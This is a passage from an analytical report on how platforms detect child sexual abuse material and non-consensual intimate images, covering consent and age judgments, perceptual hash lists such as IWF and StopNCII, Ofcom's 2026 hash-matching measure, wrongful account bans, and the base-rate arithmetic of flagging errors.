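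Even when consent is irrelevant, the image alone may not be enough to determine whether it is CSAM. Rottier and colleagues give two more examples. A caption can lead a reviewer to class an otherwise neutral picture as CSAM, although one reviewer was unsure whether text embedded in the image was legally enough. Under Dutch case law, a picture that shows nothing illegal can also count as CSAM if it belongs to a series in which at least one item shows explicit abuse. The two reviewers disagreed 22 times because only one of them recognised the series, which was the most common cause of disagreement. A classifier given only the single picture would likewise be unable to recognise the series.

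### Images that teenagers make of themselves

A 16-year-old who sends her boyfriend an intimate picture of herself may be breaking the law that protects her. Ofcom tells services to treat such a picture as illegal even if she posted it herself, because the age of the person posting is not relevant. There is a defence if the child is at least 16 and the other person is her spouse, civil partner or live-in partner in an enduring family relationship, but Ofcom thinks services should accept it only in very exceptional circumstances.

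If the boyfriend then shares the picture without her agreement, he may also commit an offence against her that depends on consent. European Union law has the same overlap. Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*, compare a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse with a 2024 directive on violence against women. The 2024 directive makes it a crime to share intimate or manipulated images without consent. It covers girls as well as women, but states that it does not affect the 2011 directive. Member states are still writing the 2024 directive into national law, and it takes effect in 2027.

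The overlap is most awkward for teenagers who are under eighteen but old enough to consent to sex (the age of consent in Europe is generally 14 to 16), because the two kinds of offence treat their agreement differently.

| What happened | Offence based on consent | Offence based on age |
|---|---|---|
| An adult agreed to the sharing | No | No |
| An adult did not agree to the sharing | Yes | No |
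| A 16-year-old agreed to the sharing | No | Possibly, depending on national law |
| A 16-year-old did not agree to the sharing | Yes | Yes |

Rigotti and colleagues argue that when the two offences overlap, respect for a teenager's sexual autonomy and consent should guide how authorities interpret and enforce the law. Otherwise, a consensual exchange between two 16-year-olds could make both of them offenders. They also worry about labelling, because the offence prosecutors choose changes how a person's conduct is described. On the other hand, a rule based only on age protects a teenager who appeared to agree only because of pressure, without requiring her to prove that she never agreed.

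Their proposal would be easier for a prosecutor to follow than for a platform. A prosecutor can interview both teenagers and read their messages. A platform would have to know that both were above the age of sexual consent in their country and that they had agreed, so it would face all the difficulties of detecting consent. It would also need to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is well beyond what the software in the NIST tests can do. A platform that ignores consent and removes any intimate image of someone under eighteen avoids these problems, but it then treats a picture a teenager sends her boyfriend the same way as her ex-boyfriend's public post of it.

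### Synthetic people with no true age

The apparent age of a person in a photograph is evidence of their actual age, which someone may be able to check, but a fully synthetic person has no actual age.

In England and Wales, the law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives. Ofcom adds that a pseudo-photograph can meet this test even if the person shown has some adult physical characteristics, or if the image clearly represents a fictional character who is a child. Recognising the character may require knowledge from outside the image.

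A synthetic person has no actual age, so a caption saying they are 25 cannot correct the impression an image gives, as a real person's birth certificate could. Age estimation software can still produce a number for such a face, but nobody can measure its error. A developer could instead compare the software's estimates with the judgments of human viewers, which would test how well it predicts what people see. Viewers may well disagree about a figure who looks between 16 and 20, and Ofcom does not specify how many of them would have to see a child.

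## Hash matching as a record of earlier judgments

Once someone has judged an intimate image and added its hash to a list, a service can recognise later copies without repeating the judgment. A match means the upload is a listed image or closely resembles one. The software relies on whoever added the entry to have judged consent, and does not assess it itself.

The same-file argument also applies to hash matching, because identical files have identical hashes on every account. But a hash list can catch NCII that no image classifier could recognise, because the person who added the hash may have known what she had agreed to. Most of the risks of hash matching therefore depend on who adds the entries, what they know, and whether anyone checks the entries.

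### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Identical files always get the same hash, and a tiny change to a file produces a completely different one. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) gives the example of software downloads, where a developer publishes a program's hash, computed with a standard function such as MD5 or SHA-256, and users hash their own copy to check that it isn't corrupt. For images, a cryptographic match is almost certain to be correct, but it finds only exact copies of a file, and many platforms compress every uploaded photograph, which changes its hash.

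A perceptual hash function works from what the picture looks like. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it aims to determine whether two images are "alike enough", even if the files differ. *Outside Looking In* (2022) notes that the service provider can set how alike is enough.

The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. The software reports a match if the distance is at or below a limit the operator chooses. The invented 16-bit hashes below are each compared with one on a list.

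| Image | Hash | Distance from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1100 0111 | 0 |
| Compressed copy of it | 1011 0110 1100 0101 | 2 |
| Another photograph taken a second later | 1001 0011 1100 0100 | 4 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0010 1011 0101 1110 | 8 |

With a limit of 3, the software matches only the compressed copy. With a limit of 5, it also matches the photograph taken a second later, which is a mistake if the woman in both agreed to the publication of only one. A looser limit finds more copies of listed images but also wrongly matches more pictures that resemble them. At any practical limit, the software can miss altered copies.

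PDQ is a perceptual hash function that Meta, then called Facebook, published in 2019. It works in three steps:

1. The software discards the colour, keeps the brightness, and shrinks the image to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. The software keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns and drops the rest.
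3. The software finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a hash of 256 bits, and Meta suggests treating two images as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would differ in about 128 of them, and the probability of a match by chance would be

(C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷,

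where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. At that rate nobody would ever see a false match. Real pictures are far less random, however. Two portraits with a face in the middle and a plain wall behind it have much the same broad pattern of light and dark, so false matches are much more common than the formula implies. PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for pictures with so little detail that many others might match them.

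These steps do not identify the person in the picture, estimate her age, or use the caption or the account. However, a perceptual hash does contain some information about the image. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) recommends treating such hashes almost as carefully as the original images.

### A list graded by reviewers

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, has kept a hash list since 2015. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025 (3,049,074 of images and 175,011 of videos), according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A trained assessor views every item and grades its severity, and a separate team checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency. In 2025 the assessors dealt with 514,831 items. They added 317,101 new ones to the list and reviewed the other 197,730 to check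 or improve existing records.

The assessors can also use information from outside the picture. The British government's Child Abuse Image Database holds police intelligence, including records of children investigators have identified. IWF says this is vital for pictures of 16- and 17-year-olds, because its analysts must be certain that someone is under 18 before they ask a website to remove an image. One police record can let an analyst get hundreds of pages about a single older teenager taken down. Once an assessor has learned a girl's age from the police and listed her picture, any service that uses the list can recognise the picture without guessing her age from her appearance.

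Graded lists can still contain errors, because even trained reviewers sometimes disagree. But the IWF knows what each of its entries shows and can reconsider an entry if somebody questions it.

In 2025 the IWF launched Image Intercept, which lets smaller companies check uploads against its list. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that by the end of that year the tool had compared 12,607,541 images and videos and found 16,339 confirmed matches, or about 0.13%. This rate depends on which websites use the tool, so it is not an estimate of how common CSAM is on the internet. It also does not show how much CSAM the tool missed on those websites, since an image that is not on the list produces no match.

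### A list made by the people depicted

StopNCII is a free tool for adults, developed by Meta and SWGfL, the British charity that runs it. A user selects an intimate image of herself, and software on her own phone or computer computes the hash, which is all that leaves the device. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the software uses PDQ or Microsoft's PhotoDNA for photographs and MD5 for videos. StopNCII sends the hashes to participating platforms, and if someone uploads a matching image, the platform reviews it under its own policies.

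The operator never sees the picture, so each entry relies entirely on the user's word that the picture is intimate, that she is the person in it, and that she was over 18 when it was taken. The operator does not ask for her name, and an email address is optional. This design is deliberate and reasonable, because few people whose ex-partner has threatened to post their pictures would want to send them to a stranger for inspection.

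| | IWF Hash List | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|
| Material | CSAM | Intimate images of adults |
| Who decides that an image belongs on it | Trained assessors | A user who says she is the person shown |
| Has the operator seen the image? | Yes | No |
| Size in late 2025 | 3.2 million hashes | 2 million images |

SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports the two million images and over 785,000 cases, or about two and a half images per case. The number of images had almost doubled in a year. The figure counts images that people have listed, not uploads that platforms have stopped. It may also count the same material more than once, because StopNCII advises people who list a video to add a few screenshots of it, and two people in the same photograph can each list it.

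Many of the two million may never have appeared online. StopNCII invites people to list an image if someone is threatening to share it, or if they are worried that someone might. Such an entry records a person's advance refusal to have the image shared on any platform that uses the list, not that anyone has committed abuse. This is better evidence about consent than a moderator's opinion, provided that the refusal came from the person in the picture.

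The list covers only images that its users know about and can obtain. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a woman named Zoe, who calls the new British rules a start but says they do not cover women who were drugged and raped. Some of these women now search the internet for pictures of themselves. A woman can list an AI-generated fake of herself if she has a copy, but somebody can generate a new one with a different hash. StopNCII accepts only nude, partly nude or sexual images, so the guest at the women-only wedding party could not list the photograph that shows her hair.

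### Ofcom's measure for intimate images

Harlan and colleagues explain that the United States already requires platforms that receive a valid removal request to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies as well. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom goes further and recommends that services look for listed images before anyone reports them. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in May, describes the aim as a list "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII's, which relies on what its users say about the images.

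About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal. The *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) from DSIT, the British government's technology department, reports broad support but also concern that unverified hashes could lead services to detect images that are not abusive.

The full text of the measure, ICU C14, is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). It applies to services where people can share images publicly. A service at high risk of intimate image abuse is covered if it mainly hosts pornography, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom. Large services are covered even at medium risk. Covered services should use perceptual hashing, or cryptographic hashing for videos if their hash list supports nothing else.

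A hash is verified if someone had determined that its image was abusive before the hash was added to the list. All other hashes are unverified, including those that StopNCII's users make on their own devices. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the upload. It may remove later matches with that hash automatically if it is confident enough in its system, and otherwise it should review them. It may handle matches with a verified hash this way from the first match.

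If a service changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match with each unverified hash counts as a first match again. This makes sense because looser settings could match pictures that the earlier ones would have excluded.

Ofcom does not set a limit for the Hamming distance. Each service has to balance precision and recall for itself, taking into account how common NCII is there, what proportion of its matches are false positives, and how well it identifies those errors. It should record its reasons in writing and review the balance at least every six months. A file-sharing site with a lot of abuse and a capable review team could therefore justify a looser limit than a site with little abuse and few reviewers.

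The measure also covers changes to the list. A service that comes across NCII missing from the databases it uses should take reasonable steps to have its hash added to each of them. If the service determines that a listed hash is not of NCII, it should take reasonable steps to have the entry removed. A harmless upload is enough to justify removal only if its hash is identical to the listed one. If the hashes only nearly match, the upload may be a different picture and the entry may be correct.

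### Who has to look at a match

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), issued in May, covers how many matches a person should look at. Ofcom adopted the final guidance on 9 September, according to *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation.

The draft sets no percentage of matches for review. More review is likely to be appropriate if a service favours recall or uses unverified hashes, unless other technology verifies the images. Less may be appropriate if the service has good reason to trust its matches and review would delay removal. A service should also consider how a mistake would harm the uploader, who might lose access to an account or income from the picture, and how quickly it could reverse the decision.

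Ofcom also wants people to check samples of past decisions, including images that the software did not match. Without those unmatched images, a service could work out its precision but not its recall.

The draft describes the review of a first match rather narrowly. In its example, a moderator determines whether the upload is an intimate image, but only if the service "does not use automated technology to determine whether the image is intimate". A nudity classifier could apparently replace the moderator. Under the code itself, the match is a reason to suspect illegal content, and whether an intimate image is illegal depends on consent. But a service that follows the example in the guidance checks only whether the image is intimate, so its only evidence about consent is the word of the user who made the hash.

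That is usually good evidence, since most people have little reason to list a picture of someone else. But when it is false, checking whether the picture is intimate will not reveal that.

### In force since September

Ofcom issued the amendments on 9 September 2026, and they came into force on 30 September (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The measure is a recommendation, so a service may protect people in other ways. A service that follows all the relevant measures in the code counts as having met its legal duty. Otherwise, it has to show that its own methods achieve as much. Ofcom (2026) has warned that services that fail to meet that duty could be fined up to 10% of their global annual revenue.

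On the day it issued the amendments, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme focused on pornography sites and messaging services. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites, which it did not name because of their nature. It had not announced a finding against either.

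These early results show that the measure has changed what some services do, but they don't include how many images the services have blocked or how often the matches were wrong. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer of immediate concern to Ofcom, but people elsewhere can presumably still see any pictures of British women on it.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), a consultation page to which it added its decisions on 16 November 2026, extends its older recommendation on hash matching for CSAM to more services and makes clear that pornography sites are included. It also recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM. These additions still have to go through Parliament. ICU C14 does not include a recommendation to look for unlisted NCII, and it is hard to see how it could. A classifier searching for new CSAM can at least look for nudity and apparent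 youth, but for images of adults it would have to detect missing consent.

### A harmless image on the list

Suppose someone lists an ordinary holiday photograph with StopNCII, by mistake or to annoy the person who took it. When the photographer posts it on a service that follows ICU C14, the upload matches an unverified hash for the first time. A moderator sees a beach and some clothed tourists and allows the post. If the two hashes are identical, the service should also try to have the entry removed. The measure handles this kind of failure best because the moderator can see the mistake in the picture.

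The measure works less well if the harmless picture is only a near match. Suppose the list contains a real case of NCII, a woman photographed against a bare wall, and somebody's passport photograph falls just within the matching limit. The moderator allows the passport photograph, and the entry rightly stays on the list. But the next upload that matches the entry is no longer a first match, so the service may remove it automatically, even if it is another passport photograph.

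Whether that is acceptable depends on how much confidence the service's results justify. After one false match at the current setting, a careful operator would tighten the limit or keep reviewing matches with that entry. A careless operator might not notice the error until the six-monthly review, and could remove quite a few innocent portraits before then.

### A performer's own pictures

A rival who wants to damage a performer's business could list her pictures with StopNCII while claiming to be her. StopNCII does not allow people to list images on someone else's behalf, but it cannot detect when they do. When the performer next posts one of the pictures on a site that uses the list, the upload will match. Checking whether the picture is intimate would not expose the false entry, because the picture is intimate and nothing in it shows that the entry is false.

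If the site has verified the performer's identity and she posts the picture on her own account, her consent is fairly clear. A reviewer might well notice this, but much depends on whether the reviewer sees the account as well as the image. Even if the reviewer restores her picture, the next site she posts it on could remove it again.

The performer might also have listed the picture herself, to stop strangers reposting it. She has not consented to those reposts, so she listed it honestly, but the entry would also match her own uploads. The hash does not record which accounts may use the picture. A service could separately record that her account has permission, but it would then be using context to interpret the match, which hash matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

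Pictures of two people are even harder to judge. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, anyone who appears in an intimate image that is shared without their consent can list it, regardless of who else is in it. If two performers made a picture together and one now objects, that performer's entry and the other's claim to have consented may both be truthful. A moderator would need to know what they agreed about later publication, and whether that agreement still binds the one who objects.

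### Consent that changes after listing

Entries for CSAM do not go out of date in the way that entries for NCII can, because a child's age in a photograph is fixed and her consent would be no defence. An entry for an adult depends on whether she consents to the picture being shared, which may change. Ofcom's definition of a verified hash refers to the time the hash was added, so the hash stays verified even if the woman later decides to publish the picture.

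A StopNCII user who changes her mind can withdraw her case with the case number and PIN she received when she created it. This removes every image in the case, so if she wants to release only one picture, she would have to list the others again to keep protecting them. If she has lost the number or the PIN, she can't withdraw the case, because StopNCII cannot recover them and will not remove hashes by email. Platforms also reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies once they have learned of a hash, so a platform may still block her picture after she withdraws the case.

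These rules make some sense as protection. An abusive partner might pressure a woman into withdrawing her entry, and that pressure would be more effective if the platform deleted every entry on request. But the rules treat a refusal as more lasting than the theory of consent would suggest, since she can give permission as well as take it back.

People can also withdraw consent they once gave. Suppose a woman allowed her partner to post a picture, then adds it to the hash list after they separate. Listing the picture, like asking for its removal, may itself withdraw her consent, and her refusal reaches the platform even if she never speaks to him.

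However, her entry may stop him posting the picture again without removing the copy he posted last year. ICU C14 tells a service to check the images it already holds when it introduces hash matching, and to check new ones after that. It does not expressly tell services to recheck old posts whenever someone adds a hash. StopNCII describes its matching in terms of later uploads, and advises people whose pictures are already online to report them to the platform first.

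### One wrong entry on many services

A shared list saves a woman from having to report the same picture to each service, but it also spreads mistakes to every service that uses it. Suppose that ten services each have a 2% chance of wrongly removing a particular lawful picture. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten remove it is 0.02¹⁰, or effectively zero, so its owner can almost certainly still post it somewhere. If all ten instead follow one list that has a 2% chance of wrongly including the picture, there is a 2% chance that all ten remove it. The average number of wrong removals is 0.2 in both cases, but the shared list concentrates them on fewer people, who then can't post their pictures on any of the ten services.

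The services' agreement would also look like strong evidence against the picture, but only one person had judged it, and ten matches with one entry are no better evidence than the entry itself.

StopNCII listed 17 participating services in late 2025, among them Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and OnlyFans, and it sends existing hashes to new services as they join. The IWF list had 54 subscribers that year. Platforms also add entries. Meta said in late 2025 that it would soon use StopNCII to share hashes of the NCII it removes with other companies, and under ICU C14, services should contribute the NCII they find. This should add hashes of many images that the women in them have never seen. It also means that one moderator's mistake can lead to removals at many other companies.

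Companies that rely on shared hash lists have difficulty checking the entries. Platforms cannot lawfully share CSAM with one another after reporting it, so it is unclear, as CircleID (2019) pointed out, who makes sure that the lists contain only illegal images. A company that receives a hash without the picture cannot look at the original, only at its own user's upload after a match.

An American court case shows what can happen if a company skips that step. Pfefferkorn's *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* describes a Verizon customer named Lawshe, who kept legal adult pornography in the company's cloud storage. Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, compared customers' files with hash lists, including one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two of Lawshe's images matched entries on the Center's list. The Center had tagged one entry as "apparent" CSAM and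 the other as "unconfirmed", presumably because its reviewer could not tell whether the person was a minor. Synchronoss reported both images immediately, without anyone looking at them.

The second report stated that Synchronoss had viewed the image and that it showed a young child. Lawshe alleged that both statements were false and that anyone who glanced at the images would have seen adults. Police arrested him because of that report, and he later got the charges dropped. The list had correctly marked the second image as "unconfirmed," but the automated system reported it as if it were confirmed.

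Lawshe sued for defamation and breach of privacy. In February 2025 a federal court held that the companies had to report the first image because it was tagged "apparent", so the law protected them. The court let the claims over the second report go ahead because the "unconfirmed" tag did not require the companies to report. Pfefferkorn thinks the ruling would have reduced careless reports, but objects that the court underestimated how much companies depend on automation. She also wonders how much a review by Synchronoss would have helped, given that the police arrested Lawshe even though, by his account, the people in the pictures were obviously adults.

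The parties settled in January 2026, and in February the court vacated its order at their joint request. The case therefore sets no precedent on how much a company must check before it reports a customer over an entry marked as doubtful.

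## The costs of the two kinds of error

The mistake that led to Lawshe's arrest cost Synchronoss nothing until he sued. The company that sets the software's threshold usually bears little of the harm from either kind of error. Wrongly flagging a lawful picture mostly harms the uploader, and missing an abusive one mostly harms the person depicted.

American law protects companies both when they report an image in good faith but by mistake and when they miss one they should have caught. ZwillGen, a law firm, argues that the first protection is necessary because companies working at scale will inevitably have to decide whether to report some images of people whose age is unclear. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit against Apple for not checking files in its cloud storage. The court treated the decision whether to use a scanning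 tool as a publisher's choice, for which Apple was not liable.

An American company can choose not to look for CSAM. But Pfefferkorn explains that a company that knows about apparent CSAM and fails to report it risks a fine of six or seven figures, so a company that does look has good reason to report anything doubtful. Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 after scanning data for training AI models. It later said that it had over-reported to avoid missing anything, and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives.

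### What a miss costs

Removing a post like the one Jane's ex-boyfriend made stops new viewers from finding the picture there, but it does not delete the copies that earlier viewers saved. Suppose each viewer has a 1% chance of saving a copy. The probability that at least one of 100 viewers saves a copy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 500 viewers it is over 99%. A picture can easily reach 500 people within the 48 hours that American platforms have to act on a removal request.

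Harlan and colleagues describe lasting psychological harm that affects survivors' personal, social and professional lives. They cite a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found that more than 2.3 million American women had had intimate images of them shared without their consent. They also report that 95% of the people interviewed by Refuge, the domestic abuse charity, were dissatisfied with how platforms responded, though people who seek help from a charity may have had worse experiences than most. The survey shows that the harm is common, but its total is not limited to images that platforms missed, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the harm a better classifier would prevent.

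Misses can also silence people. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) cites research on women journalists who faced online attacks of all kinds. Of these women, 30% said they censored themselves and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was considering threats against a journalist that Meta acted on only after she complained to employees she knew.

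Ordinary users may have to rely on the press to get a moderation decision reversed. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, reports that users had complained to Facebook about AI-generated videos of coaches abusing young athletes. Meta replied that the videos broke no rules, then changed its mind when the journalist followed up.

If a classifier misses a photograph of child abuse, the child may still be in danger. In 2021 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). That count included two toddlers whose fathers had photographed them for a doctor.

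### What a wrongful accusation costs

One of the fathers, a San Francisco man named Mark, took the photographs in February 2021 because his son had an infection and a nurse asked to see them before a video consultation. His phone backed them up to Google, where a classifier for previously unseen CSAM flagged them. Two days later, Google disabled his account, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his phone carrier, so he lost his number and could not receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other accounts.

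Google reported him too. The police obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark to tell him because his number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and it had since found a video in his account that it also considered problematic. Mark thought the video was probably an innocent one of his wife and son.

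According to The New York Times, a human moderator would have checked the photographs before Google reported them. The moderator could easily have repeated the classifier's mistake, because the information that would have cleared Mark was in a conversation with a nurse. The same thing happened to the other father, Cassio, in Houston a day later. Police cleared him once he showed them his messages to the pediatrician.

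Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither man got his account back, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once the newspaper had raised her case. Google now reviews up to two appeals in such cases and closes any later ones.

These cases show how much harm a false accusation can do, but they are too few to establish how often false accusations happen. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) reports that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, 2,700 people lost their accounts by mistake.

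Similar complaints about Meta became common in 2025. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* draws on more than 500 people who said Meta had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. A former teacher, whom the article calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed, and a human moderator confirmed the decision. Meta restored the account in late July with an apology, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about his case. He feared the police would come to his door. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether Meta had banned her over a picture of herself and a friend in bikini tops, since they look younger than they are. Meta never told her the reason, but errors in age estimation make her guess plausible.

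Meta denied that it had a wider problem with Instagram or Facebook accounts. The people who contacted the BBC were self-selected, and some may have broken the rules. But Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised them, which is hard to explain if the decisions were sound.

Schneider (2025) notes in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta also widened its grounds for a ban that July to include liking or saving child abuse content. The change came too late to explain Ryan's first ban, but it means that if Meta mislabels one popular post, everyone who liked it could be at risk of a ban.

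The complaints continued in 2026. WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* describes a private tutor and a student who sometimes works at a preschool, both banned over alleged child exploitation. The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its account-ban case, many from people who said they had lost accounts for the same reason but had never posted such material. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a community organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged CSAM after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

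Meta says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June. The 13% figure doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are, so a system could make fewer mistakes and still do more harm if more of them were wrongful bans. The Wire's *Meta says it removed 160000 advertiser accounts in India* reports that Meta removed 4 million accounts worldwide for child exploitation in 2025. If even 1% of those removals were wrong, they affected 40,000 accounts.

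### Ten million uploads

A system that rarely misjudges an image can still be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose people upload 10 million images, of which 1,000 are abusive. The system catches 95% of the abusive images (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate). It would then flag 950 abusive images and about 10,000 acceptable ones. These figures are invented and generous, and no classifier that sees only the image could detect missing consent this accurately.

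| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 950 / 10,949, or about 9%. In general, if *b* is the share of uploads that are abusive (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Flags would also be more accurate if abusive images were more common. On a site where a tenth of uploads are abusive, 99% of the same system's flags would be correct.

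A classifier's score can hide this problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and acceptable images, and it gives a new image a score of 0.93, which is an accurate probability for images mixed in that proportion. The odds of abuse in that mix are then 93 to 7, or about 13 times the starting odds of 1 to 1. Among the 10 million uploads, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying those odds by 13 gives a probability of abuse of about 0.13%, not the 93% an operator might read from the score.

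In 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made a base-rate argument against scanning plans in the European Union. A commissioner had described the scanners' accuracy as "significantly above 90%", and EFF replied that this would produce millions of false flags across billions of messages. EFF also reported that LinkedIn had confirmed CSAM in only 31 (41%) of 75 accounts reported to European authorities after hash matches. It also cited a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts that classed 75% of them as non-malicious, meaning that people had shared the images out of outrage or as a bad joke. This is weaker evidence because it describes the users' motives, and the images may well have been illegal.

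False flags can harm abused children too, because they take up investigators' time. If the police can investigate only 1,000 of the 10,949 flagged images and choose them at random, they will find about 87 that are abusive. If a stricter setting flagged only 1,000 images, 700 of them abusive, the police would find all 700, even though recall would drop from 95% to 70%. They could get some of the same benefit at the looser setting by investigating the highest-scoring images first.

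### When a flag justifies action

Whether 9% is high enough depends on what the service does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged image is abusive, C_FP the cost of acting wrongly, and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the service acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p*C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)C_FP < *p*C_FN,

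which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as wrongly hiding a post, hiding is justified when the chance of a violation is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a wrongful ban and police report do five times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for banning and reporting the author is 5/6, or about 83%. A flag with a 9% chance of being correct therefore justifies hiding the post but not banning its author.

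If each wrongly hidden post counts as one unit of harm, hiding all 10,949 flagged images does 9,999 units of harm, while leaving them up does 19,000 (950 misses at 20 units each). Banning and reporting every uploader, assuming one image each, would avoid those 950 misses but do as much harm as about 50,000.

Once the service has hidden the post, failing to ban its author mainly risks further posts, but failing to report CSAM could leave a child with an abuser. If that failure were ten times as bad as a wrongful report, the threshold for reporting would be about 9%, almost exactly the precision in the example. This is a serious argument for reporting on weaker evidence than a ban requires. The harm from a wrongful report also depends on what it contains. A report that correctly listed the image as not viewed by anyone would have been less dangerous to Lawshe than one that listed it as viewed.

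A second check can raise the probability that a flag is correct before a service takes drastic action. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the abusive images and wrongly confirm 5% of the acceptable ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so precision rises to 63%, which is still too low for the ban. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would wrongly confirm only 5% of the images the classifier got wrong. Those images are likely to be the hardest to judge, and a reviewer with no more context than the classifier may make the same mistake, as probably happened to Mark.

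Meta can disable an account after a single item of child sexual exploitation content. Under the cost rule, this makes sense only if Meta is very sure about the item. The Oversight Board criticises the lack of intermediate penalties. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It restricts their access to live broadcasting, which many people never use, and eventually bans the accounts. The Board suggests time-limited suspensions where there are mitigating factors. These would also help where the evidence is uncertain. If a wrongful suspension were about as harmful as a miss, a service could suspend an account when there was a 50% chance it had broken the rules, which is too uncertain for a permanent ban.

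### Whether a restriction can be undone

The low threshold for hiding a post is based on the assumption that wrongly hiding it does little harm. Qiwei and colleagues argue that temporarily restricting consensual content is often reversible, while failing to intervene in sexual violence causes irreversible harm. This is convincing when a service hides a single post for a few hours while somebody checks it, because the service can restore the picture but nobody can recall copies that viewers have saved.

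The argument is weaker when timing matters. Wallace reports that Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of its national day of action on 17 October 2026. Restoring the account could not make up for the lost time. The BBC also spoke to the owner of a Dutch dress shop who lost clients after Meta banned her in April 2025 for another alleged violation. Meta reinstated the shop's account months later, but that didn't bring back the sales. If a performer earns $3,000 a month from subscriptions and a service hides her page for ten days, she could lose $1,000, plus the later payments of any subscribers who leave.

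Sex workers and civil-liberties groups have long objected that platforms under pressure to avoid misses also remove lawful sexual material. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, and the Sex Workers Project joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* in support of Omegle, a chat site that a child's parents had sued.

Performers have reason to worry about the cost rule, because a small change in the relative cost of a miss, which nobody can measure precisely, can determine whether they can use the service at all. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 intimate images are NCII and nothing in the pictures shows which, so each image has a 5% chance of being NCII, slightly above the threshold of 1/21. Hiding all of them costs 950 units and hiding none costs 50 × 20, or 1,000, so under the rule the service would hide every intimate image. If a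 miss cost only 18 times as much as a wrongly hidden post, the service would hide none.

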